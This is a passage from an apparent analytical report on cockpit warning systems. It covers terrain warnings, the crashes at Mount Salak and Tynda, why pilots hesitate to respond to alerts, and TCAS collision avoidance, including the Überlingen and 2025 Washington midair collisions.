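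**Displays and navigation.** Newer airliners have electronic map displays that show the crew their position, and better navigation equipment, including satellite receivers. Airlines usually acquired these together with improved terrain warnings, so accident rates for newer aircraft reflect all three. ICAO credits all three. Young gives most of the credit to modern cockpits and improved navigation, and treats the warnings as an addition. A crew that knows its position clearly may never fly close enough to high ground to need an alarm.

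**Training.** The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation, set up an international task force in 1992 to halve CFIT accidents in five years. The task force had more than 150 members and distributed a risk checklist in six languages and a two-volume training package. Young thinks the effort worked, but the evidence is the same fall in accidents that the equipment makers cite. Training and warnings also strengthen each other, so their contributions can't simply be added up.

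Accidents can also fall without any requirement for warnings. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association cited a study showing that CFIT accidents in American general aviation, which is mostly private flying, fell 44 percent in three years, from 121 in 1991 to 68 in 1994. The FAA did not require GPWS on private aircraft at the time. Some of the drop may have been chance or a decline in flying, but any before-and-after comparison from the 1990s has to allow for trends like this.

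But a general improvement in flying can't explain why CFIT fell faster than other kinds of accident. Whatever reduced it was aimed at helping crews know where the ground was. CFIT was the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when an American government and industry safety team began work on it in the late 1990s. Potter reported that loss of control in flight had overtaken it by 2006. In Boeing's figures for 2008 to 2017, loss of control killed 1,129 people on board, nearly twice as many as CFIT.

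Terrain warnings probably account for a substantial part of the fall in accidents, and perhaps the largest part on aircraft that went straight from no warning to a terrain map. Nobody has isolated their share, and the evidence doesn't show that they caused the whole sevenfold drop. The rival explanations matter less for the question of control, because most of them also leave the flying to pilots. A controller's radar alarm, a glideslope, a map display and a training course all give people better information or skill. The main exception is the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft through the autopilot and which turned American 965 toward the mountains.

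### The accidents that remain

The aircraft in the 2025 accident had a terrain warning system. On 24 July, an Angara Airlines Antonov An-24, a Soviet-built turboprop, struck trees on a hilltop while preparing to land at Tynda in the Russian Far East. All 48 people aboard died. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia, completed its final report in January 2026.

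The crew had set their altimeters to show height above sea level, but they were flying heights measured from the airport. The aircraft was therefore about 600 metres lower than they believed. AeroInside's *Angara AN24 at Tynda on Jul 24th 2025* lists the committee's contributing factors. The crew were not ready for airports that had changed to the sea-level setting, and the controller gave them a sea-level pressure they had not asked for. The airport's secondary radar, which would have shown the controller their altitude, was out of service.

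The aircraft had a ground proximity warning system. Simulations that its developer ran for the investigators indicated that it should have sounded about five minutes before impact, according to FlightGlobal. The cockpit recorder captured no alert until 3.7 seconds before impact. The committee concluded that the crew had most likely inhibited the alert with a button on the instrument panel, although the rules forbid this in flight. The system automatically cancels the inhibition below 15 metres, which was roughly the aircraft's height when it reached the trees. Neither account specifies whether the unit had a terrain map, but five minutes was ample time to climb with or without one.

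The Tynda crash does not appear in the manufacturers' records, because the An-24 is a turboprop. None of the 36 jet accidents Boeing lists for 2025 was a CFIT accident, so someone who looked only at jets could conclude that the problem had disappeared.

CFIT remains a larger problem in business aviation. AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* reports that 38 CFIT accidents involving turbine business aircraft killed 114 people between 2017 and 2025. Most business aircraft already have terrain warnings. Richard Meikle, who leads the NBAA's work on these accidents, said that "the primary limitation is crew response to warnings". In 1998 the NBAA asked the FAA to exempt corporate aircraft from the terrain map rule.

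Thirty-eight accidents in nine years is about four a year, the same as in Volpe's sample from 1985 to 1995. The two counts may cover different countries and types of aircraft, and business flying has grown, so the risk per flight has probably fallen. AVweb doesn't say how many of the 38 aircraft had a working system. But if the equipment prevented 95 percent of crashes, a comparable fleet would have had to fly about 20 times as much to still have four a year. AOPA's doubt about how crews would respond looks much stronger now than when the FAA set it aside.

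Private flying accounts for many more accidents, and much of it is in small piston aircraft that the American rules never covered. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, describes a November 2026 briefing by the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American government and industry group. The committee estimates that general aviation has about 40 CFIT accidents in a typical year, about half of them fatal. More than three-quarters happen in daylight, and over half of those in visual conditions. Some involve power lines and other wires, which pilots may not see in time even in clear weather.

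Flying by sight into cloud is especially deadly. The committee studied 41 accidents, and all 11 in which the pilot had done this were fatal. Six of the 11 pilots had qualified to fly on instruments.

The committee believes that better displays and other aids to awareness have reduced these accidents, but it also lists automation among the causes. Pilots who rely heavily on an autopilot lose practice at flying by hand, as Bainbridge would have predicted. An autopilot can also hold a heading or altitude while ice builds up or a sensor fails, so the pilot may not notice the problem until it is serious. Some autopilots in small aircraft can't compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, so they will hold a course into a hillside without any alarm.

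## What pilots do when the warning sounds

Airline pilots learn to respond to a "pull up" warning with a full-power climb and to work out later whether the warning was real. Some crews have instead explained the warning away, waited for it to stop or switched it off. On an aircraft with a terrain map, the crew's response is probably the weakest part of the protection against hitting terrain.

### The response drill

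Under IATA's 2019 guide, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and firmly raises the nose to near the angle that would trigger the stall warning. The other pilot checks that the engines are at maximum thrust. The crew keep climbing until the warning stops and they are sure the aircraft is safe. They may turn while climbing if they can see, or if everything they know suggests that doing so is safest, but they should not steer by the terrain display.

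IATA tells crews flying at night or in cloud to act immediately on cautions as well as warnings, without stopping to diagnose them. By day or in clear weather, crews can correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on training crews, *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.290 Ground proximity detection*, gives pilots less discretion. A pilot may respond to a warning as mildly as to a caution only in clear daylight, and only if it is immediately obvious that the aircraft is in no danger. Otherwise the pilot climbs without delay and keeps climbing, even if the warning stops, until the crew can see that they will clear the ground or are above the safe altitude for the area. The crew also checks that the speed brakes are retracted, a step that the crew of American 965 missed.

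The CAA defines false, nuisance and genuine alerts only for the reports that crews write afterwards. It does not want crews to classify an alert while it is sounding. This makes sense in cloud, because a pilot would need facts such as the aircraft's position and true height to classify the alert, and the alert has just put those facts in doubt.

Cautions leave the pilot more choice. Depending on the alert, the right response may be to descend more slowly, extend the flaps, lower the gear or, in clear conditions, turn away from the terrain. Business Aviation Insider's *NBAA Safety Committee Works to Reduce Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* gives a procedure in which crews first evaluate whether a caution needs any action but respond to a warning immediately. IATA's rule for night and cloud does not include that evaluation step, so how much discretion a pilot has after a caution at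 night depends partly on which procedure the operator has adopted.

Climbing at once, as airliner drills require, can be unsafe when the crew cannot climb safely into cloud. Aerossurance's *HTAWS Technology* (2015) describes an air ambulance helicopter that crashed in Tennessee before dawn in October 2013, killing all three people aboard. It was flying near an unlit 140-foot tower and a water tower, and it lacked the equipment for instrument flight. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had entered cloud and lost control while responding to an obstacle alert. No alert data survived, so the alert is an inference.

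Crews can practise the drill in a simulator. The UK CAA's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007), a notice to airlines, recommends two exercises. In the first, the pilot flies level toward high ground in clear weather and must wait for the "pull up" warning before climbing. The pilot sees how late the warning comes and that a correct climb still clears the ground. In the second, a simulated controller directs the pilot toward similar ground in poor visibility, and the pilot decides when to respond.

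### How quickly pilots respond

Honeywell's units record each alert from 20 seconds before it sounds to 10 seconds after. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell analysed these recordings from the 18 million flights used in the earlier breakdown of alert causes, and Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, describes the results. Ishihara counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft's nose rose more than 1.4 degrees after the alert. Among pilots who responded, the most common delay was two seconds.

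Pilots took about the same time to respond to every type of alert, and their response rates were similar for "terrain, terrain", "too low, terrain" and the "pull up" warnings. He had expected them to respond faster and more often to "pull up" than to milder alerts. The only alerts that stood out were warnings of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), which pilots responded to most often, and "too low, gear", which came second.

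Similar rates could mean that pilots take cautions seriously or that they take warnings lightly. The recordings can't show which is true because they don't include the date, time or weather. Many of the alerts may have sounded in clear daylight, when standard procedures did not require a response. *Indispensable Upgrades* (Bateman, 2008) explains that Honeywell left out the date and the aircraft's registration under agreements with airlines and pilots' associations in 1995. This protected pilots' privacy but makes it impossible to separate alerts they could reasonably override from those that called for an immediate climb.

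The two-second delay is encouraging because it is well within the five seconds allowed in the earlier calculations for Mount Illimani. But it covers only the pilots who responded, and anyone who took longer than ten seconds would count as not responding.

The 1.4-degree threshold is also crude, because it shows only that the nose began to rise, not that the pilot flew a full climb. The captain of National flight 193, who only slowed his descent, might have passed this test. About two-thirds of the alerts for a fast descent came below 200 feet, where a pilot would soon raise the nose to land anyway. The measure could also miss a correct response. For example, extending the flaps is a reasonable response to "too low, flaps" but need not raise the nose.

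In 65 percent of terrain alerts, neither pilot had selected the terrain display, so the crew had less information to judge whether the alarm was plausible.

### What 47 percent measures

IATA's analysis of 51 CFIT accidents and incidents from 2008 to 2017 found that pilots had not responded adequately to a terrain warning in 24 of them (47 percent). This figure is easy to confuse with one in IATA's earlier study, *CFIT* (2016), which found that 47.7 percent of 67 accidents happened during approach.

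The sample leaves out most of the crews who climbed and landed safely, so the 47 percent is not the share of all warnings that crews mishandle. The 24 failures would amount to a 10 percent failure rate if there were 240 genuine warnings, or 1 percent if there were 2,400, and the 51 cases could look the same either way.

The figure may also understate the problem among crews who had a usable warning. In IATA's 2016 study of nine accidents, one aircraft hit the sea close to the runway without triggering a terrain alert, and a simulation suggested that another crew had a continuous "pull up" warning for only the last five seconds. It would be unfair to blame either crew for responding badly. If the 51 cases include accidents like these, the failure rate among the remaining crews was above 47 percent.

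Going by this figure, better responses might have prevented up to roughly half of these accidents and incidents, if the aircraft could still have cleared the ground. IATA accepted in 2016 that nine accidents were too few to show trends, and recommended a study of near misses.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The UK CAA's 2007 notice gives results from recordings of ordinary flights between April 2005 and March 2006, covering 37 percent of UK flights. The recordings contained 54 hard ("pull up") warnings. Twelve were genuine, and all 12 crews reacted well within the expected time.

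Twelve successes are too few to show that crews almost always respond. If crews failed one time in five, a run of 12 successes would happen about 7 percent of the time. But if they failed 47 percent of the time, the chance would be about one in 2,000. So 47 percent is far too high to be the general failure rate, at least for British airline crews in that year.

The CAA was more worried about false and nuisance warnings, which it found were about seven times as common as genuine ones. It feared that crews who often heard them would begin to react more slowly. The recordings alone give a lower ratio, 42 unwanted warnings to 12 genuine ones, or 3.5 to one. The CAA also used pilots' reports, which probably explains the difference. It suspected that pilots were reporting some warnings wrongly or not at all.

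Laboratory experiments support this fear. Student pilots in the experiment described earlier complied less with an alarm as its false alerts increased. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested the effect directly in 1995, with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they ignored most alarms when most were false. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

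With seven unwanted warnings for each genuine one, an alarm is true one time in eight. The pilots in the British recordings answered all 12 genuine warnings. If they had responded to those odds as the laboratory participants did, they would have answered only one or two. One likely reason for the difference is that ignoring a true alarm in a laboratory doesn't kill anyone. Another is that airline pilots have a drill and often have other evidence about where they are, so they don't have to treat all alarms alike.

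Experienced air traffic controllers also seem to resist the effect. A 2009 analysis by Wickens, Rice and colleagues covered 495 alerts warning American controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, nearly half of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there missed more of the true alerts or responded to them later.

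Airline pilots also hear so few of these warnings that it is hard to become used to them. The CAA estimated about 26 hard warnings per million flights across the UK fleet. At that rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career can expect about 0.4 of them. Most pilots would never hear one, and only about one in 20 would ever hear a genuine one. However, Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* cites Flight Safety Foundation research which found that a terrain warning can cause surprise and stress because it is so unexpected.

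Honeywell did not dispute the CAA's rate. FlightGlobal reported that the company's own analysis of 500,000 flights by large commercial aircraft in 2005 suggested as many as 60 warnings per million departures. Bateman argued the problem was largely fixable. He attributed about two-thirds of unwanted warnings to database errors, and Honeywell supplied database updates and improved software for free. Still, he thought a single false alert was too many: "It hurts us, the credibility of the warning."

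A year later Bateman put the rate of unwanted alerts at less than one in 20,000 flights on aircraft with current software and databases and a direct GPS connection. But more than half of the 18,000 large jets with Honeywell's system lacked that connection, and many airlines had never updated the database. The pilots who got the false alarms often had no say in this, because the airline decides what to install.

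Warnings are also routine in some places, which averages don't show. In one of the accidents in IATA's 2016 study, investigators thought the captain might have heard terrain warnings on the same approach before, in clear weather. Other pilots told the investigators that they could not fly the approach without setting off the alarm. A pilot may hear no warnings for years elsewhere and still learn to expect one at a particular airport, where the terrain could leave little room for error. IATA wants approach designers to check their approaches against the warning limits.

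### Mount Salak, 2012

*Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) describes a demonstration flight in a new Sukhoi Superjet that took off from Jakarta on 9 May 2012 with 45 people aboard. The captain had more than 10,000 hours of experience and had been the lead test pilot when the Superjet's terrain warning system was certified. A representative of a possible customer sat behind him in the cockpit.

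The crew asked to descend from 10,000 feet to 6,000 and then to circle. The minimum safe altitude for the area was 6,900 feet, but the controller, who was handling 13 other aircraft, thought the Superjet was a military fighter and approved the request. The crew's chart had little terrain information, and low cloud covered most of the ground. While the aircraft was pointing toward flat land near the coast, the captain showed his guest the terrain display and said there was no terrain problem at that moment. They then talked about fuel consumption, and neither pilot noticed when the aircraft stopped circling and headed for Mount Salak.

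The first alarm, "terrain ahead, pull up", sounded 38 seconds before impact. Six calls of "avoid terrain" followed, meaning a climb might not be enough and the crew might also need to turn. Both pilots' screens switched to the terrain map. "What is that?" the first officer asked. The captain turned the warning system off and suggested it might be a database problem. Neither pilot spoke for the next 20 seconds. The aircraft hit a nearly vertical ridge at about 6,000 feet, and everyone aboard died.

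*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, concludes that the crew might have avoided the mountain if they had responded within 24 seconds of the first warning, which was 14 seconds before impact. The estimate comes from test pilots who flew the same path in a simulator, according to *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012*, a summary of the accident. Test pilots who know what is coming may do better than a surprised crew, but 24 seconds is much longer than the usual response time of two seconds.

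The captain's guess was understandable, since Honeywell's breakdown suggests that bad data causes far more look-ahead alerts than real danger does. People who know a warning system well also know how it fails, which may have made a harmless explanation come to mind more easily. His mistake was to act on the more likely explanation when being wrong would be fatal. He could have climbed first and looked into the database from a safe height.

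When the Superjet's pilot inhibited the system, he also silenced the warnings that could have shown him he was wrong. A pilot who ignores an alarm may still change his mind when it keeps sounding. The Superjet had one other alarm, which warned that the plane was close to the ground with its landing gear up, but it sounded only seven seconds before impact, too late to help.

### Smolensk and Ketchikan

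Unlike the captain at Mount Salak, the crew of a Polish Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M had a particular reason to expect an alarm as they approached Smolensk, in western Russia, on 10 April 2010. The Interstate Aviation Committee found that the terrain warning system was on, but the airport was missing from its database, so even a normal landing would probably have set off the alarm. The plane crashed in fog, killing all 96 people aboard, including the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński.

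The crew continued down with the alarm sounding and hit trees short of the runway. An alarm that sounds on both safe and dangerous approaches can't help a pilot tell them apart. In clear daylight the crew could have looked out of the window instead, but fog blocked their view. The drill required them to climb and abandon the landing. A crew bound for an airport the warning system doesn't list therefore needs to decide before the descent how they will confirm their height and what weather would make the approach too risky.

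In Alaska, the alarm was always in conflict with ordinary flying. On 25 June 2015, a de Havilland Otter floatplane taking cruise-ship passengers on a sightseeing trip hit a mountainside near Ketchikan, killing all nine people aboard. The NTSB found that the terrain alert switch was set to inhibit. The aircraft's Class B equipment was designed to alert in level flight with less than 700 feet of terrain clearance, but the company's pilots could legally fly by sight at 500 feet. A pilot who followed the rules could set off alerts for much of a trip, and the company's pilots routinely inhibited them.

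Switching off the alerts was a reasonable way to deal with the noise on a clear day. It became dangerous when cloud hid the mountains, because the pilot then needed the alerts and had to remember to restore them at a busy moment. In 2016 IATA said that current terrain warnings were poorly suited to visual flying in mountains, and that pilots who hear too many will ignore them or switch them off. It asked manufacturers to develop systems that work better for such flights. Stricter discipline alone would leave pilots with an alarm that is wrong most of the time.

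Pilots should still be able to inhibit the warning, since they need some way to stop a continuous alarm caused by a failed sensor or a false satellite position. The accidents at Ketchikan and Mount Salak suggest that the value of this option depends on when pilots use it. Inhibiting the warning for a known fault, with an automatic end or a reminder that the inhibition is on, is safer than doing so out of habit or reflex.

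### Canberra, 2025

Successful recoveries rarely receive a full investigation, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published one in *Descent below lowest safe altitude and ground proximity alert involving Cirrus SR22T* (2026). On the evening of 2 October 2025, a private pilot with one passenger was flying a single-engine Cirrus to Canberra, at first through cloud and then through turbulence. The pilot had prepared for one type of approach, was cleared for another, and tried to reprogram the navigation computer during the descent. The pilot later rated the workload at nine out of ten.

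The aircraft flew straight where it should have turned, and the controller gave the pilot headings for another runway. The controller, working in Melbourne, had not realized that night had officially begun a few minutes earlier, and used the daytime wording for a visual approach. The night wording would have reminded the pilot to stay at the assigned altitude until the lights beside the runway showed the correct descent path. The path to this runway is also steeper than usual, so an approach that looks normal from the cockpit is too low. For most of the descent before the alarm, the lights would have shown four reds, which means the aircraft was far too low.

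Two or three nautical miles from the runway, the pilot heard "terrain, pull up" and levelled off about 500 feet above the ground. The pilot could see the runway lights and the horizon, but not the ground below. The pilot flew level for at least half a minute, until the aircraft met the correct path, then descended and landed safely.

Under the airline drill, the pilot should have climbed because it was night, so levelling off was too weak a response. It worked because the aircraft was too low on its approach and had no higher ground immediately ahead, but the pilot could not see the ground to confirm that. The captain of National flight 193 also made a partial correction, and the aircraft ended up in the water. The Cirrus pilot had less guidance than an airline crew because the aircraft's manual gave no instructions for responding to a terrain alert.

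The aircraft did not record its terrain alerts, so the ATSB estimated their timing from the flight path and the pilot's memory. It calculated three periods when a warning was possible, one of which coincided with the aircraft levelling off. The investigators concluded that the aircraft stayed well below the correct path until the alarm alerted the pilot. The brief spoken warning helped an overloaded pilot, whom the controller had also failed to protect, regain effective control and land at the intended airport.

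### Why pilots hold back

The NBAA (2026) launched a survey in March to find out why business pilots don't respond to terrain warnings in time. Richard Meikle, who leads the work, said that response rates in the industry data his group had reviewed were "generally quite poor". He added that they varied little between cloud and clear air, day and night, or mountains and flat land.

If that is right, it weakens the most charitable explanation for the missing responses in Honeywell's recordings, which is that pilots could see they were safe. It also contrasts sharply with the 12 prompt responses in Britain. But business crews fly to a wider range of airports than airline crews do, and their training and supervision vary more. The NBAA's announcement also doesn't give a response rate or explain how the group separated genuine warnings from false ones, so the two findings may conflict less than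 they seem to.

Meikle suspects that some crews think they have more time than they do, while others don't believe the warning is legitimate. Pilots generally know how the system connects to the rest of the aircraft, he said, but their instructors don't always explain the logic behind its alerts. The survey also covers where unwanted alerts occur. Pilots have already reported them on a long visual approach to Henderson Executive Airport, near Las Vegas. The NBAA plans to use the answers in recommendations to manufacturers, which is sensible because some crews may have good reason to doubt the warnings.

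The NBAA has also written simulator scenarios based on past cases. In one, the crew receive a wrong altimeter setting and follow a descent path that the computer calculates from it. Their instruments show them exactly on the path while the aircraft is dangerously low. The pilots have good reason to think the alarm is faulty, because all the other instruments agree. Experiencing the error in a simulator may do more to change that belief than another instruction to obey the alarm.

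Pilots may also fail to act on a warning because the one who believes it is not the one flying, and a survey of individual pilots may miss this. In a crash on 28 July 2010 that IATA examined, the crew heard 15 "pull up" warnings in the last 70 seconds. The first officer also warned the captain several times. The captain did not respond appropriately, and the aircraft began to descend. The first officer clearly understood the danger but did not take over.

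Both pilots received the warning, and one of them drew the right conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it, or the confidence to use that authority against a captain. IATA recommended that airlines let the pilot who is not flying start a climb away from the ground, and that they encourage and enforce an "emergency authority" for a junior pilot to take control.

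## Other warning systems that leave the action to a person

Engineers have also built warning systems for midair collisions and for low oxygen during surgery that leave the action to a person, with more mixed results than for terrain. The ground doesn't move, and the right response to a terrain warning is nearly always to climb. A collision between two aircraft is harder to prevent because the other aircraft has its own crew and a controller may be instructing both. A surgical patient whose oxygen level falls may recover without anyone noticing, or die despite a prompt response.

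### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The United States has required it on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, as Wagner (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, an NTSB presentation. It needs no ground equipment. Its computer sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast that distance is shrinking.

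The computer uses these two numbers to estimate when the aircraft will be closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners closing at 720 knots would meet in 35 seconds if they were 7 nautical miles apart, as would two closing at 120 knots from about 1.2 nautical miles. A limit based on time therefore gives crews about the same time to react in both cases. But it works badly when aircraft converge slowly. At 12 knots, they would be only about 700 feet apart before the time fell to 35 seconds, so the computer also applies a minimum distance. It runs similar tests on altitude so that traffic passing well above or below doesn't set off an alert.

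The FAA describes two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, with the longer times at higher altitudes. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and sees an amber circle on a display. The advisory helps them look for the other aircraft and prepares them for an instruction, but they must not manoeuvre yet. At 15 to 35 seconds, the computer issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", unless the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

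If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers choose at the same moment and their choices clash, one reverses its choice. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) calls this a tie-break reversal. The crews don't need to talk to each other, but the system depends on both following their instructions.

### Risk reduction and compliance

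Around 2001, EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic across Europe, estimated that the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 if both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow it (*ACAS Safety Letter*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 simulated encounters based on American traffic. When both crews responded, the risk of a near collision was 1.59 percent of the risk without TCAS, a reduction by a factor of about 63. The figure for the previous software version was 1.61 percent, so that upgrade explains almost none of the difference between the two estimates. The choice of encounters probably explains more.

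These figures, like Volpe's 95 percent for terrain maps, assume that pilots respond. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) tested that assumption in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,256 initial resolution advisories, about one for every 7,200 hours. They examined the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

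*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the study, reports that crews followed only 38 percent of the advisories. In 58 percent of cases they did not comply or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the share that flew the opposite way at 34 percent.

The 38 percent figure is too harsh, however, because it depends on what the aircraft was doing eight seconds after the advisory. Under international guidance, a pilot should react within five seconds and then change the flight path with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responded as the designers expected, but took the full five seconds to react, would therefore narrowly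 fail the test. An aircraft that was climbing when the advisory came would need longer, and might still be climbing at eight seconds and so be counted as going the "opposite" way.

Twelve seconds after the advisory, compliance was much better, but crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Many of these errors may not have been very dangerous. According to FlightGlobal, 64 percent of the advisories were instructions to level off. These typically sound when an aircraft is climbing fast toward its assigned altitude and another is flying just above it, so the crew already intends to stop in time. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews also frequently mishandled instructions to climb or descend, however long the instructions lasted. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, business and military crews.

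If crews' responses meant that TCAS gave no protection in a third of dangerous encounters and its full benefit in the rest, it would reduce risk by a factor of less than three instead of 25. The real loss is probably smaller, since a slow or partial response is often better than none. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the advisory correctly.

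The study did not examine why crews failed to comply. One likely reason is that crews often have another source of instructions. FAA guidance quoted by Werfelman lists reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later FAA scrutiny among the factors that can undermine TCAS. Wording has also contributed, as some pilots responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by manoeuvring the wrong way. According to the FAA, the current software says "level off, level off" instead. The crew of National flight 193 had a similar problem with "pull up".

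### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo, Italy, to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened.

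A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The controller was working at two screens and paying more attention to a delayed Airbus. He did not know that technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

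| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154M |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | – | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the pilot starts down |
| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Descending |
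| 8 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back on the controls for a moment, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, and he did not notice the Boeing crew's report. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

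The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, and both descended. Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the descending Boeing would have passed beneath it.

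The Tupolev crew do not deserve most of the blame. Their airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described controllers as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Their simulators had no TCAS, so they could not practise using it. Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS over a controller, but Albright (2012) notes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that ICAO's rules did not address the conflict.

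The danger was known before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard had nearly collided in what Albright calls nearly identical circumstances. EUROCONTROL was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1*, which urged crews to follow TCAS, when the Überlingen collision happened, and it added a note of sympathy at the end.

### What the controller lost

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO adopted that principle. Under its procedures, controllers also must not change an aircraft's flight path once the pilot reports a resolution advisory, until the conflict is over.

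The rule gives pilots more effective control because they can act on a current instruction from a computer that is coordinating with the other aircraft, without first deciding whom to believe. But the controller loses authority. Controllers could previously expect an instruction to a crew in conflict to stand, but now they may not direct the aircraft at all for perhaps half a minute.

Some humans lose control here while others gain, and the zero-sum claim doesn't describe that well. The pilots still fly the aircraft, and TCAS gives them grounds to overrule the controller. The trade seems right at Überlingen, where the controller had full authority but little effective control. He noticed the conflict late, did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received, and gave the wrong position for the Boeing. He wanted the aircraft to miss each other, and a rule that took the decision away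 from him would have made that more likely.

The controller does lose some control over other goals, such as keeping these aircraft away from everyone else. An aircraft that suddenly leaves its altitude may fly toward a third one, and the controller may not know it has moved until a pilot has time to report it, which took the Boeing crew 23 seconds. The BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop automatic transmission of TCAS instructions to controllers. This would let the controller plan around the manoeuvre, though it would not restore the controller's authority.

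Pilots also give up some discretion with TCAS. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as calling it "a semi-automatic system" that allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. The case for strict obedience is stronger than with terrain warnings, because a pilot who ignores TCAS can make it dangerous for the other crew to obey. The Boeing pilots followed their advisory and descended into the Tupolev's path. The current software is better at reversing its instructions when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, but at least one crew still has to follow them.

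### Washington, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter while landing at Washington National, the airport where TWA flight 514 had been unable to land in 1974. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people aboard them died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

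Before the DCA midair collision, the helicopter crew told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. In testimony that includes the investigators' analysis, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) explains that the instructor aboard had probably fallen into a habit of saying so before finding the traffic. The controller was doing two jobs and relied on the crew's assurance.

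TCAS on the jet sounded "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart, and the jet was at about 450 feet, turning to line up with the runway. The alert did not give the helicopter's position. A pilot would have had to check a display and then search outside, where city lights hid the helicopter for the next nine seconds. The pilots had also been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory without seeing a threat.

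At a greater height, TCAS would next have issued a resolution advisory. But it suppresses these below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb, because they would otherwise sound too often during normal flying near airports. The pilots reacted about one second before impact. The NTSB thought they would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, and that this might have prevented the collision.

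The same kind of compromise left the Markair crew without a terrain warning on their approach to Unalakleet. At Washington, the crew got information about the traffic but no instruction, which was of little use to two busy pilots at night. Many of the airline's pilots did not know the height at which the instructions stop, so they could have taken the lack of one as a sign that the traffic was not a serious threat.

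Investigators simulated several improvements. A system that announced the helicopter's position would have alerted the crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, would have given its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but it has the same height limits. When investigators lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent. A version for helicopters, still in development, cut that risk by more than half with no change to the jet's equipment.

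These simulations show what would have helped on this flight, but not how many needless instructions a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary landings, where an unnecessary climb has its own risks. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits first and require them only if they prove safe. It also recommended that traffic alerts include the other aircraft's position, that displays show which way it is heading, and that airliners switch to ACAS X. Helicopters in the busiest airspace would get their own version of the system once the standard is ready. Pilots would still do the flying under all these measures.

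### Pulse oximetry

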